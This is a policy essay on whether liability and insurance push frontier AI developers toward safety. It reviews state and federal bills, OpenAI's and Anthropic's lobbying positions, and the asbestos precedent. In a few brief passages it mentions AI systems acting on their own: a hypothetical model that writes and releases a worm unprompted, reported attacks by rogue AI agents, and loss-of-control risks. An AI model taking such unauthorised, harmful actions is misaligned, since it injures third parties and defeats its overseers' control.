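Trout now thinks competition does more than the risk of insolvency to make developers neglect catastrophes. Leaders of these companies believe the first to build much more capable AI could win an enormous market and perhaps shape the future of humanity. Money spent on preventing a rare disaster does little to help a company get there first. A startup that falls behind may also lose its investors, which is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit over an accident that will probably never happen.

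As evidence, Trout cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, about as many wanted more of it, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected, but one change of wording is weak evidence for that.

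Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Overconfidence makes the problem worse. People often treat a very small probability as zero, and the founders of young companies tend to be optimists. Companies in older industries that have lived through disasters usually manage such risks better. Insurers have more practice with rare events, and those that have survived tend to charge extra when they are unsure of a risk. But an underwriter may earn a bonus for selling a policy this year and leave the losses to a successor.

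Trout uses a thought experiment to argue that money is not the main issue. Trout's instinct is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an instinct, though many people would share it.

If the $80 billion reserve in the thought experiment would not slow a developer down, an insurance premium probably wouldn't either. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year. A $200 million premium would be about 0.3% of that, and even the $1.2 billion premium in the earlier example would be less than 2%.

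Trout accepts that if fair premiums were an insurer's only tool, competing developers would face the same choices as before. The argument for insurance therefore rests on the insurer's power to set conditions, carry out its own safety research and refuse cover. An insurer doesn't mind which of its customers wins the race, so it has no reason to let one of them cut corners to get ahead. Trout expects this to produce a minimum level of safety across the industry, but not necessarily the best level for society. It would work only if the law required developers to have cover, since a rich developer could otherwise turn down the policy and avoid the insurer's conditions.

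### AI exclusions and new insurers

In 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing business policies to pay for most of the AI accidents up to then, such as invented facts and copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read an unclear policy in the customer's favor. Insurers have since begun to remove the ambiguity.

Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three optional exclusions from ISO, an organization that drafts standard wording for American insurers. All three apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses against common injury and damage claims:

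- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) if they arise from generative AI.
- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- Another excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. She expected many to adopt them soon, but nobody would know how many until businesses renewed their policies.

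If a company's insurance excludes harm caused by AI and its chatbot injures a customer, the company still owes damages but has to pay them itself. That could give a company with plenty of money a reason to take more care, but a small company might be unable to pay, leaving the victim with nothing. Businesses that lose their cover may also ask AI developers to promise to pay for any harm that a model causes. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus already discloses indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) that have no upper limit. Exclusions could therefore increase developers' exposure even if the law stays the same.

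*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes four government measures to build a strong insurance market, so that insurance becomes "an accelerator, not a brake". This aim is in tension with the hope that insurers will make AI safer, because an insurer that acts as a regulator sometimes has to slow AI development or adoption.

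Specialist insurers have started to offer policies written for AI. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has published a safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines insurance with audits against that standard. Armilla, a Canadian company, assesses AI products and arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses when they perform badly. Both companies mainly serve businesses that sell or use AI products. Their standards may help a careful seller win customers, but those standards address ordinary failures, where Trout expects insurance to add least.

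### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that a severe incident could expose the company to liability, and that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

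Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus, partly because investors could sue over any they left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz argues that the company plays down the danger to look like a normal business. But the statement about insurers is more specific than a general warning about AI, and it is consistent with Trout's estimate of how much insurers can cover.

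The company's insurance has already fallen short on a much smaller loss. Sellers reports that the company's policies did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive.

The disclosure is also some evidence that Anthropic considers the threat of liability credible. A company that expected courts or lawmakers to protect it from the cost of a catastrophe would have less need to warn investors about a gap in its insurance. The disclosure doesn't show that the company will support any particular safety rule.

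### Who would pay under four proposals

Suppose a developer worth $150 billion causes a disaster that does $400 billion of damage, and a court holds the developer liable for the full amount. The insurance amounts in the table are invented, and each row assumes that victims can collect everything the developer owns.

| Remedy | Who would bear the $400 billion | Reason for developers to police one another |
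|---|---|---|
| Broad mandate with $1 billion of cover | Developer $150 billion, insurer $1 billion, victims $249 billion | Very little |
| Narrow mandate with a $20 billion industry mutual | Developer $150 billion, mutual $20 billion, victims $230 billion | Strong, but only for the mutual's share |
| Government cover above $20 billion of private insurance | Developer $150 billion, insurers $20 billion, government $230 billion | Little, unless a rival's disaster raises everyone's charges |
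| Shared residual liability | Developer $150 billion, other developers $250 billion | Strong |

A legislature could pass a broad mandate that requires every AI company to carry a modest amount of insurance for all kinds of harm. Trout considers this the worse kind of mandate. Much of the money would go toward routine accidents, which customers and existing insurers already discourage, and many insurers would compete for the business by asking few questions. If the law allowed it, a developer could buy its policy from a captive, an insurer it owns, and no outsider would examine its models.

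The Texas oil bonds show that a modest requirement can improve an industry's record, but mainly through its effect on small companies. A requirement of $1 billion would probably do little to change a frontier developer's behavior.

**A narrow mandate and a mutual.** Trout prefers a narrow insurance mandate that would cover only catastrophes and push the major developers into a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If five developers shared the mutual's losses equally, a $20 billion claim would cost each of them $4 billion. Each would therefore want to know whether the others were careful. The mutual could send inspectors to check, whereas no developer would admit inspectors at a rival's request.

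The mutual would have great power, because refusing to cover a developer would effectively shut it down. Its owners could use that power to keep out new competitors, or agree on lax standards that let all of them keep racing. A mutual for AI would probably need a regulator alongside it, as the nuclear insurers have.

It is also unclear which laws the mutual would support. Trout expects it to do some lobbying for stricter safety rules, but an insurer can also reduce its claims by persuading legislators to narrow liability. An independent insurer would not want to narrow it too far, because without liability nobody would need its policies. A mutual doesn't have that reason for restraint, since its owners pay the premiums and would be glad to stop.

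**Government as the last-resort insurer.** Governments often pay for disasters because voters expect them to help. A developer that expects a bailout has less reason to be careful. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government should charge developers premiums for this protection, based on the risk each one creates. For disasters too large for anyone to compensate, the premium would in effect be a tax on risk, and the government could spend the revenue on safety.

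American experience with such programs is discouraging. The National Flood Insurance Program has long struggled to set adequate prices, even though floods are far more common than AI catastrophes. The federal terrorism insurance program charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites a study that found evidence that the program made insurers less careful than similar programs in other developed countries did. The program did achieve its main aim of getting more businesses to buy private cover. A government program for AI could do the same by covering losses above a fixed amount, so that private insurers would know the most they could lose.

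In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state funds that make insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor. The developer that caused the catastrophe would normally have to exhaust its own resources first, which limits moral hazard.

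This would give developers a direct financial interest in one another's safety. If a company's share was 30%, and a rival had a 1% yearly chance of leaving $250 billion unpaid, the rival's risk would cost that company $750 million a year on average. Persuading the rival to halve the risk would be worth $375 million a year. Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on outside audits and perhaps forming mutuals, as many large American law firms have done. The law might need to exempt this cooperation from antitrust rules.

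Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating this from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. All three are easy to measure, but they reflect a developer's size rather than its care, so a company could reduce its share by shrinking but not by improving its containment. A better formula would include the results of safety audits, although developers would then dispute every audit.

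The shares might also be too large to collect. In the example, the developer with a 30% share would owe $75 billion, probably at a time when investors were selling stock in every AI company. Friedman also recognizes that it may sometimes be unwise to bankrupt the developer responsible, for instance if a less careful competitor would buy its models. In that case, the other developers could start paying earlier and treat the money as a loan. The scheme works only if courts first hold the responsible developer liable, so it depends on the underlying liability law.

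Of the four proposals, Friedman's has the clearest connection to political support for safety rules. A developer that has to pay for its rivals' disasters gains from any law that makes those rivals more careful, even if it already takes the same precautions. But it would gain just as much from repealing the scheme, and it would have good reason to oppose its adoption. Reactor owners accepted a similar duty in return for a cap on their liability, but Friedman's proposal offers AI developers no cap.

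## What AI developers have done when lawmakers proposed liability

A developer that might have to pay for a disaster can support rules that make disasters less likely, or it can try to remove the liability. American lawmakers have proposed both safety rules and liability relief since 2024, so developers have had to take public positions. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that came close to giving developers immunity. Anthropic opposed it and said that following safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. But both companies have proposed that Congress override some state AI laws, and neither asked for stricter liability in the federal frameworks they published that June.

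### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm". That term included mass casualties from certain weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

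The bill gave victims of a disaster no new right to sue. The state attorney general could seek damages and, for a first violation that caused harm, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, which is small next to $500 million of damage. The duty of reasonable care might have mattered more, because victims could have cited a breach of it in an ordinary negligence suit. The bill also voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers, and it let courts hold affiliated companies liable if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid paying.

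The first, harsher version of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and certify it under penalty of perjury, and it let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm occurred.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Meta, which published the weights of its models, objected that the original developer could be liable for what other people did with them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should handle risks to national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

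In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for amendments so that the state would not enforce safety measures in advance but would hold companies responsible if they caused a catastrophe. The quality of a company's safety plan would then help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. This fits poorly with the claim that liability leads developers to favor safety rules, because Anthropic proposed liability as a partial replacement for those rules.

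Wiener made several changes in August:

- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance".
- The perjury provision went, and so did a proposed new state agency.

Courts would also have compared a developer's safety plan with its competitors' plans. This comparison would have helped a company with a better plan, though a good plan alone would not have decided the case.

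Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk of xAI said California should probably pass it. Kwon sent his letter after Wiener had announced the amendments, so the harsher early terms do not explain OpenAI's opposition. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

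### Disclosure without new liability

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law creates no new liability for harm caused by a model.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and later explained that the law formalizes practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow" and keeps companies from quietly abandoning them as competition intensifies. By the company's own account, the law required little that it was not already doing, so the endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept costly rules. It is still some evidence, because Anthropic gave up the option of dropping those practices later.

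OpenAI concentrated on avoiding duplicate rules. In August 2025, it asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. An Illinois bill the next year included both options and also protected developers from lawsuits.

SB 53 can affect a negligence case even without new liability. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, plaintiffs can use the framework as evidence against the developer.

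### Illinois's SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model (PPC Land, 2026).

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

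The protocol had to summarize the company's tests, the risk levels at which it would act, its safeguards and its security for unreleased models, though the company could redact trade secrets. But the bill had no measure for enforcing the protocol, Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. A developer might have qualified by accurately describing weak precautions.

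Under SB 3444, a developer could also count as compliant by accepting the EU's requirements for the most capable models or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that American developers had signed the EU's code and worked with the federal government's testing center. The bill therefore required little that the leading developers were not already doing, which made it closer to an immunity than to a safe harbor, as defined earlier.

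The shield was also misdirected, because it protected developers only when the harm was very large. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 60 people, they could still sue for negligence, but if it injured 600 in one of the two ways the bill described, they would have to prove recklessness or intent. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this set the bar for companies "very low", since the law usually disregards a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous.

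In the worm case, the patients' families might have kept their claim because the company's researchers had prompted the model to write the worm. If the model had written and released the worm without being asked, the company would have had a much better argument for protection.

### Why OpenAI supported it and Anthropic did not

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified in support of SB 3444. She warned against a patchwork of state requirements that "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", and argued that state laws can work if they lead toward a common federal system. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

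These are reasons for uniform safety duties, and they explain why the bill accepted European or federal commitments and would have stopped applying once Congress passed overlapping rules. But they do not justify freeing a careless developer from liability for a catastrophe. SB 53 created common duties without a liability shield, and a shield in one state would have made liability law less uniform across the country.

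Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, since victims could still have sued over reckless or intentional harm and over smaller accidents. But his criticism of the bill is informative because its liability shield would have protected Anthropic too.

Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It would also have set up a reporting system for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. A developer would have been liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The bill would have left existing liability for catastrophes unchanged.

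SB 3444 had poor prospects from the start. Secure AI, an advocacy project, told Wired that 90% of the Illinois residents it had polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. By mid-April, Cunningham himself had written that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers. OpenAI told Politico that it would keep working with states on a consistent framework, with penalties like those in California and New York.

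Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, proposed an insurance requirement, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. Neither company's Illinois position included such a requirement.

### SB 315

Illinois eventually passed SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require such audits.

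*Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office to a federal bill that borrows from SB 315, names SB 315 and the California and New York laws as sources of standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers. That list includes neither a liability shield nor a new right for victims to sue, so SB 315 appears to leave negligence law largely unchanged. Either side in a lawsuit could still use the audits as evidence of how careful a company had been.

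OpenAI praised SB 315 in early June, before it became law, as part of an emerging consensus on frontier safety. This is better evidence of support for safety rules than its backing of SB 3444, because SB 315 imposes a real duty by requiring outside audits, and OpenAI did not make its praise conditional on a liability shield. But it also wanted Congress to replace the state laws with a national one.

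### Two federal frameworks

OpenAI published its plan for that national law on June 2. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews it clause by clause. Under the plan, developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire auditors every year. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

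OpenAI wrote that the law should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". Less than two months earlier, it had backed a bill that excused careless developers from liability for the most severe harms. Khan observes that the new wording states a position but does not set a standard. OpenAI did not specify what level of care a developer would owe, who could sue, or whether obeying the federal rules would protect a company. Its objection to blanket safe harbors also does not rule out safe harbors with conditions, like the ones Ball designed.

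OpenAI also wanted Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". That wording might cover lawsuits under state law. A document from the Senate Commerce Committee criticized a 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI, arguing that the Supreme Court counts common law and product liability claims as regulation, so the ban would have blocked suits over deaths. If Congress used OpenAI's phrase without an exception for lawsuits, developers could gain a protection that OpenAI had not openly requested.

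Khan also warns that developers might get relief from state rules years before most of the federal duties had any force. Congress could displace state laws at once, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring some of the risks that CAISI would evaluate, and there are few qualified auditors.

Eight days later, Anthropic published its own framework, which proposed mandatory tests for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and give independent evaluators access to their best models. The government would also need some way to block or deter dangerous releases, and Anthropic listed several options, including going to court.

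Anthropic says Congress should preempt state law only after passing rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and should even then leave state common-law claims alone. It also says compliance should not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". The company was proposing new duties for itself while rejecting the legal protection that a company exposed to liability would be expected to want in return.

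A wish to reduce legal costs does not easily explain that position. But taking it did not cost Anthropic much, because Congress had not offered the company a safe harbor, and a developer that passed an independent evaluation could still show the result to a jury.

### Liability proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to increase developers' exposure to liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty, and a product that is unreasonably dangerous or defective. The bill would settle the dispute over whether AI counts as a product for these claims.

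Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could all sue. Contracts could not waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability, and states could pass stronger protections. The law would apply to harm that happened before it passed if the suit came afterwards. But it covers harm to a "business or consumer", which might leave out strangers such as the patients in the worm case.

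If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, one provision can make a business that deployed its system liable instead. Business customers would then have a reason to check whether a developer was careful, insured and rich enough to pay, which could lead them to press developers for safety. But a hospital or a bank would be no more able than the developer to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

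Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted these product liability rules in its June framework. It is easier for a developer to accept that existing claims should survive than to ask Congress for new ones.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require large developers to follow published safety plans, submit to audits and pay licensed organizations to judge whether their precautions are good enough. It would also bar states from regulating the development of models for three years. Trahan's office says the draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims. The draft shows that Congress can give companies a single set of safety rules without taking away victims' right to sue.

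The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many in the industry have favored preemption to avoid complying with a patchwork of state laws. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter". Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act.

By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach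 of the new duty and whether they would lose their state negligence claims. Those two details determine whether developers' exposure to liability would rise or fall.

After the hacking incidents of that summer, more lawmakers turned to liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that at the end of September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to stop attacks by rogue AI agents. Holding both makers and users liable would spread the burden, but it could lead to disputes over which of them should have prevented an attack.

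Trahan followed on October 7 with a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are the group most exposed in a catastrophe and worst served by terms of service and product law. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

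Like the RISE Act, these bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, so proposals like Trahan's will probably have a better chance of passing, although President Trump could veto them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had also been sending congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The draft required independent evaluators to report dangerous findings to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the model. The model would have to threaten at least $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend it.

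Critics thought Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its public position. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and that the draft preempted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should preempt state laws only in return for very strong federal rules.

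Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft's treatment of liability in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the text "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that the damage threshold did not absolve companies. Under the draft, a state court could therefore make a developer pay damages after a catastrophe but could not suspend a model to prevent one.

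Mowshowitz thinks the high bar for blocking a model prioritized Anthropic's business interests. Cimino responded to such criticism by saying that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. In June, according to an analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Fear of arbitrary government action explains the draft better than fear of lawsuits does, since the draft limits what officials can do but doesn't restrict victims' claims.

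Cimino promised to revise the preemption language. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said in December that congressional offices had asked for the text, that staff had gone beyond their intended task, and that he had not read the text. The draft is still evidence of what people at the company were prepared to show legislators.

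### Amodei's November proposal

Amodei outlined a new law at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles:

1. risk assessment requirements
2. testing and auditing
3. evaluators who work inside the companies
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
5. pacing the development of frontier AI

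All five are ways of controlling a developer before anything goes wrong, and liability is not among them. Anthropic's clearest statement on lawsuits is still the June framework, in which it held that safety rules should leave them in place.

The November proposal also seems to step back from the October draft on state law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the November proposal as a federal floor, which would let states keep or pass stricter rules.

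### The positions compared

The table sorts these positions into support for binding rules, rules in exchange for protection, protection alone, and opposition. "Protection" can mean relief from lawsuits or from state regulation, so the table specifies which.

| Developer | Proposal | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta | SB 1047 (2024) | Opposition |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 (2024) | Cautious support for binding rules, after amendments that weakened enforcement before harm |
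| Elon Musk of xAI | SB 1047 (2024) | Support for binding rules |
| Anthropic | SB 53 (2025) | Support for binding rules |
| OpenAI | SB 3444 (2026) | Close to protection alone, from lawsuits |
| Anthropic | SB 3444 and SB 3261 (2026) | Opposition to the first, support for binding rules in the second |
| OpenAI | Its June 2026 blueprint | Rules in exchange for protection from state regulation |
| Anthropic | Its June 2026 framework | Support for binding rules, with narrow preemption allowed |
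| Anthropic | Its October 2026 draft bill | Rules in exchange for protection from state regulation |
| Dario Amodei | His November 2026 proposal | Support for binding rules |

None of these is the bargain the theory predicts, in which a developer accepts demanding safety rules in return for protection from lawsuits. SB 3444 offered that protection but required too little of developers. The developers' own federal plans include substantial duties, but mainly in exchange for relief from state regulators.

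By that standard, OpenAI's June blueprint and Anthropic's October draft belong in the same category. OpenAI's blueprint would give no agency the power to block a model, while Anthropic's draft would let a judge block one after a difficult hearing. Anthropic's draft was also clearer that victims would keep their claims.

The positions of Google, Meta and xAI in 2026 are harder to determine, because OpenAI and Anthropic took the most prominent positions on the Illinois bills. A developer's persistent silence counts against the claim that liability exposure makes developers want safety rules, by the standard set out at the start.

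### Testing other explanations

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 3444, although a catastrophe would have cost them roughly similar amounts. Both sold general-purpose models, and investors valued each at hundreds of billions of dollars in the spring of 2026. Something other than exposure to catastrophic claims must explain why they disagreed.

**Beliefs about risk.** Amodei writes that worries about AI's risks led to the founding of Anthropic, and the company has supported safety rules fairly consistently. It has also accepted some sacrifices, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which Amodei announced in his November essay. But OpenAI's June blueprint also warned about loss of control and self-improving AI, so stated beliefs don't distinguish the two companies very well. Anthropic's beliefs also don't explain why its October draft made dangerous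 models so hard to block.

Differences in business model may explain some of these positions. Meta's objection to SB 1047 fits its practice at the time of giving away model weights, since it could not monitor or withdraw a model after publishing it. Google told the White House in 2025 that developers often have little control over how customers use their models, a natural argument for a company that supplies models to many other businesses. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a very large consumer audience that includes teenagers, whereas Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. SB 3261's liability for harm to children would therefore have cost OpenAI more, and Anthropic could support the bill at fairly little expense. Business models explain positions on SB 3444 less well, because it offered every frontier developer the same protection from claims over catastrophic harm.

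**Reputation.** Amodei describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He believes this leads competitors to copy those practices. A company that recruits this way would lose some of its appeal to recruits by supporting a liability shield, even if the shield saved it money in court. If reputation were the main motive, the company's private proposals should be weaker than its public ones. The confidential October draft was weaker than the June framework on preemption and blocking, but not clearly weaker on lawsuits, and Cimino described it as an incomplete translation of the framework. OpenAI's change of tone after the criticism of SB 3444 also fits a concern for reputation.

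OpenAI is defending suits over deaths that families link to ChatGPT, including Adam Raine's. SB 3444's liability shield would not have covered those cases, because each involves far fewer than 100 victims. The suits might have made OpenAI's executives more anxious about liability in general, but Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims and still did not support the shield.

A desire to avoid conflicting state laws best explains OpenAI's record. It preferred federal rules to SB 1047 in 2024, asked California to accept European and federal commitments in 2025, and complained of a patchwork of state laws in Illinois in 2026. Anthropic has also asked for a federal standard, partly for national consistency. Like the carmakers in the 1960s, both companies would accept some national regulation to escape a growing number of state rules. But neither needed a liability shield to get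 uniform rules, so this motive doesn't fully explain OpenAI's support for SB 3444.

OpenAI may have sought immunity simply because trying was cheap. In the earlier example, the imaginary $50 billion developer expected to pay $350 million a year under a safety standard with no legal protection, and lobbying for immunity cost it $20 million. If it can still accept the standard after failing to win immunity, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 6%. OpenAI's decision to back the shield in April and accept audits without one in June resembles this strategy. The comparison is rough, because a shield in one state is worth much less than immunity everywhere, and OpenAI never described its choices in these terms.

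Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposed framework covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending, so most startups would be exempt. Khan notes that under OpenAI's similar plan, audits and evaluations would still add costs for a startup trying to reach the frontier. The safety rules would give established developers that advantage over startups whether or not anyone could sue, so a company that wanted it would have no particular reason to preserve the right to sue as well.

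Political spending suggests how much the companies care about state regulation. Meta started a political committee in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These sums are larger commitments than a letter or an hour of testimony, but they were meant to influence AI regulation in general, and nobody can tell how much of the money concerned liability.

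## How quickly liability changes companies

Developers now replace their leading models every few months, while lawsuits usually take years and sometimes take decades. Four intervals matter:

1. from the harm to the first lawsuit
2. from the lawsuit to payment
3. from exposure to safer practice
4. from exposure to a changed position on regulation

A lawsuit's effects on a company can take very different amounts of time. The company might change a product on the day a family sues, pay the family two years later, and never change its position on safety rules.

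### Asbestos

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 until he became too ill to work in 1969. He sued 11 manufacturers that year and died before the trial. A jury awarded about $79,000, and in 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict, ruling that manufacturers who knew or should have known of a danger had to warn insulation workers about it. The case was the industry's first major defeat under strict products liability, and thousands of other workers then sued.

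Much of the delay occurred because mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Companies also hid what they knew. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, settled 11 workers' claims in 1933 on condition that their lawyer bring no more. Two years later, the president of another manufacturer wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Plaintiffs' lawyers did not obtain the letter until 1977.

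Johns-Manville faced about 16,500 suits when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, nine years after the Borel ruling. A trust for its victims opened in 1988 and soon ran short of money. The trust later cut its payments to 10%, and then 5%, of each claim's value.

American companies cut their use of asbestos faster than the courts compensated plaintiffs. Use peaked in 1973 and had fallen by more than half by 1980. But federal limits on workers' exposure also began in the early 1970s, so the lawsuits explain only part of the fall.

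The companies' first political response was to seek relief from the lawsuits. Johns-Manville was supporting federal compensation bills by the late 1970s. The most ambitious bill reached the Senate floor in February 2006, 33 years after the Borel ruling. It would have replaced asbestos lawsuits with a $140 billion trust fund, funded by companies and their insurers. Many companies that expected heavy losses in court supported it, while others objected that they would pay more into the fund than they expected to lose in court. The bill won 58 votes on a procedural motion that needed 60 and went no further. It would also have banned most asbestos products, but this would have had little effect on American manufacturers, which had largely stopped making them.

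### Tobacco

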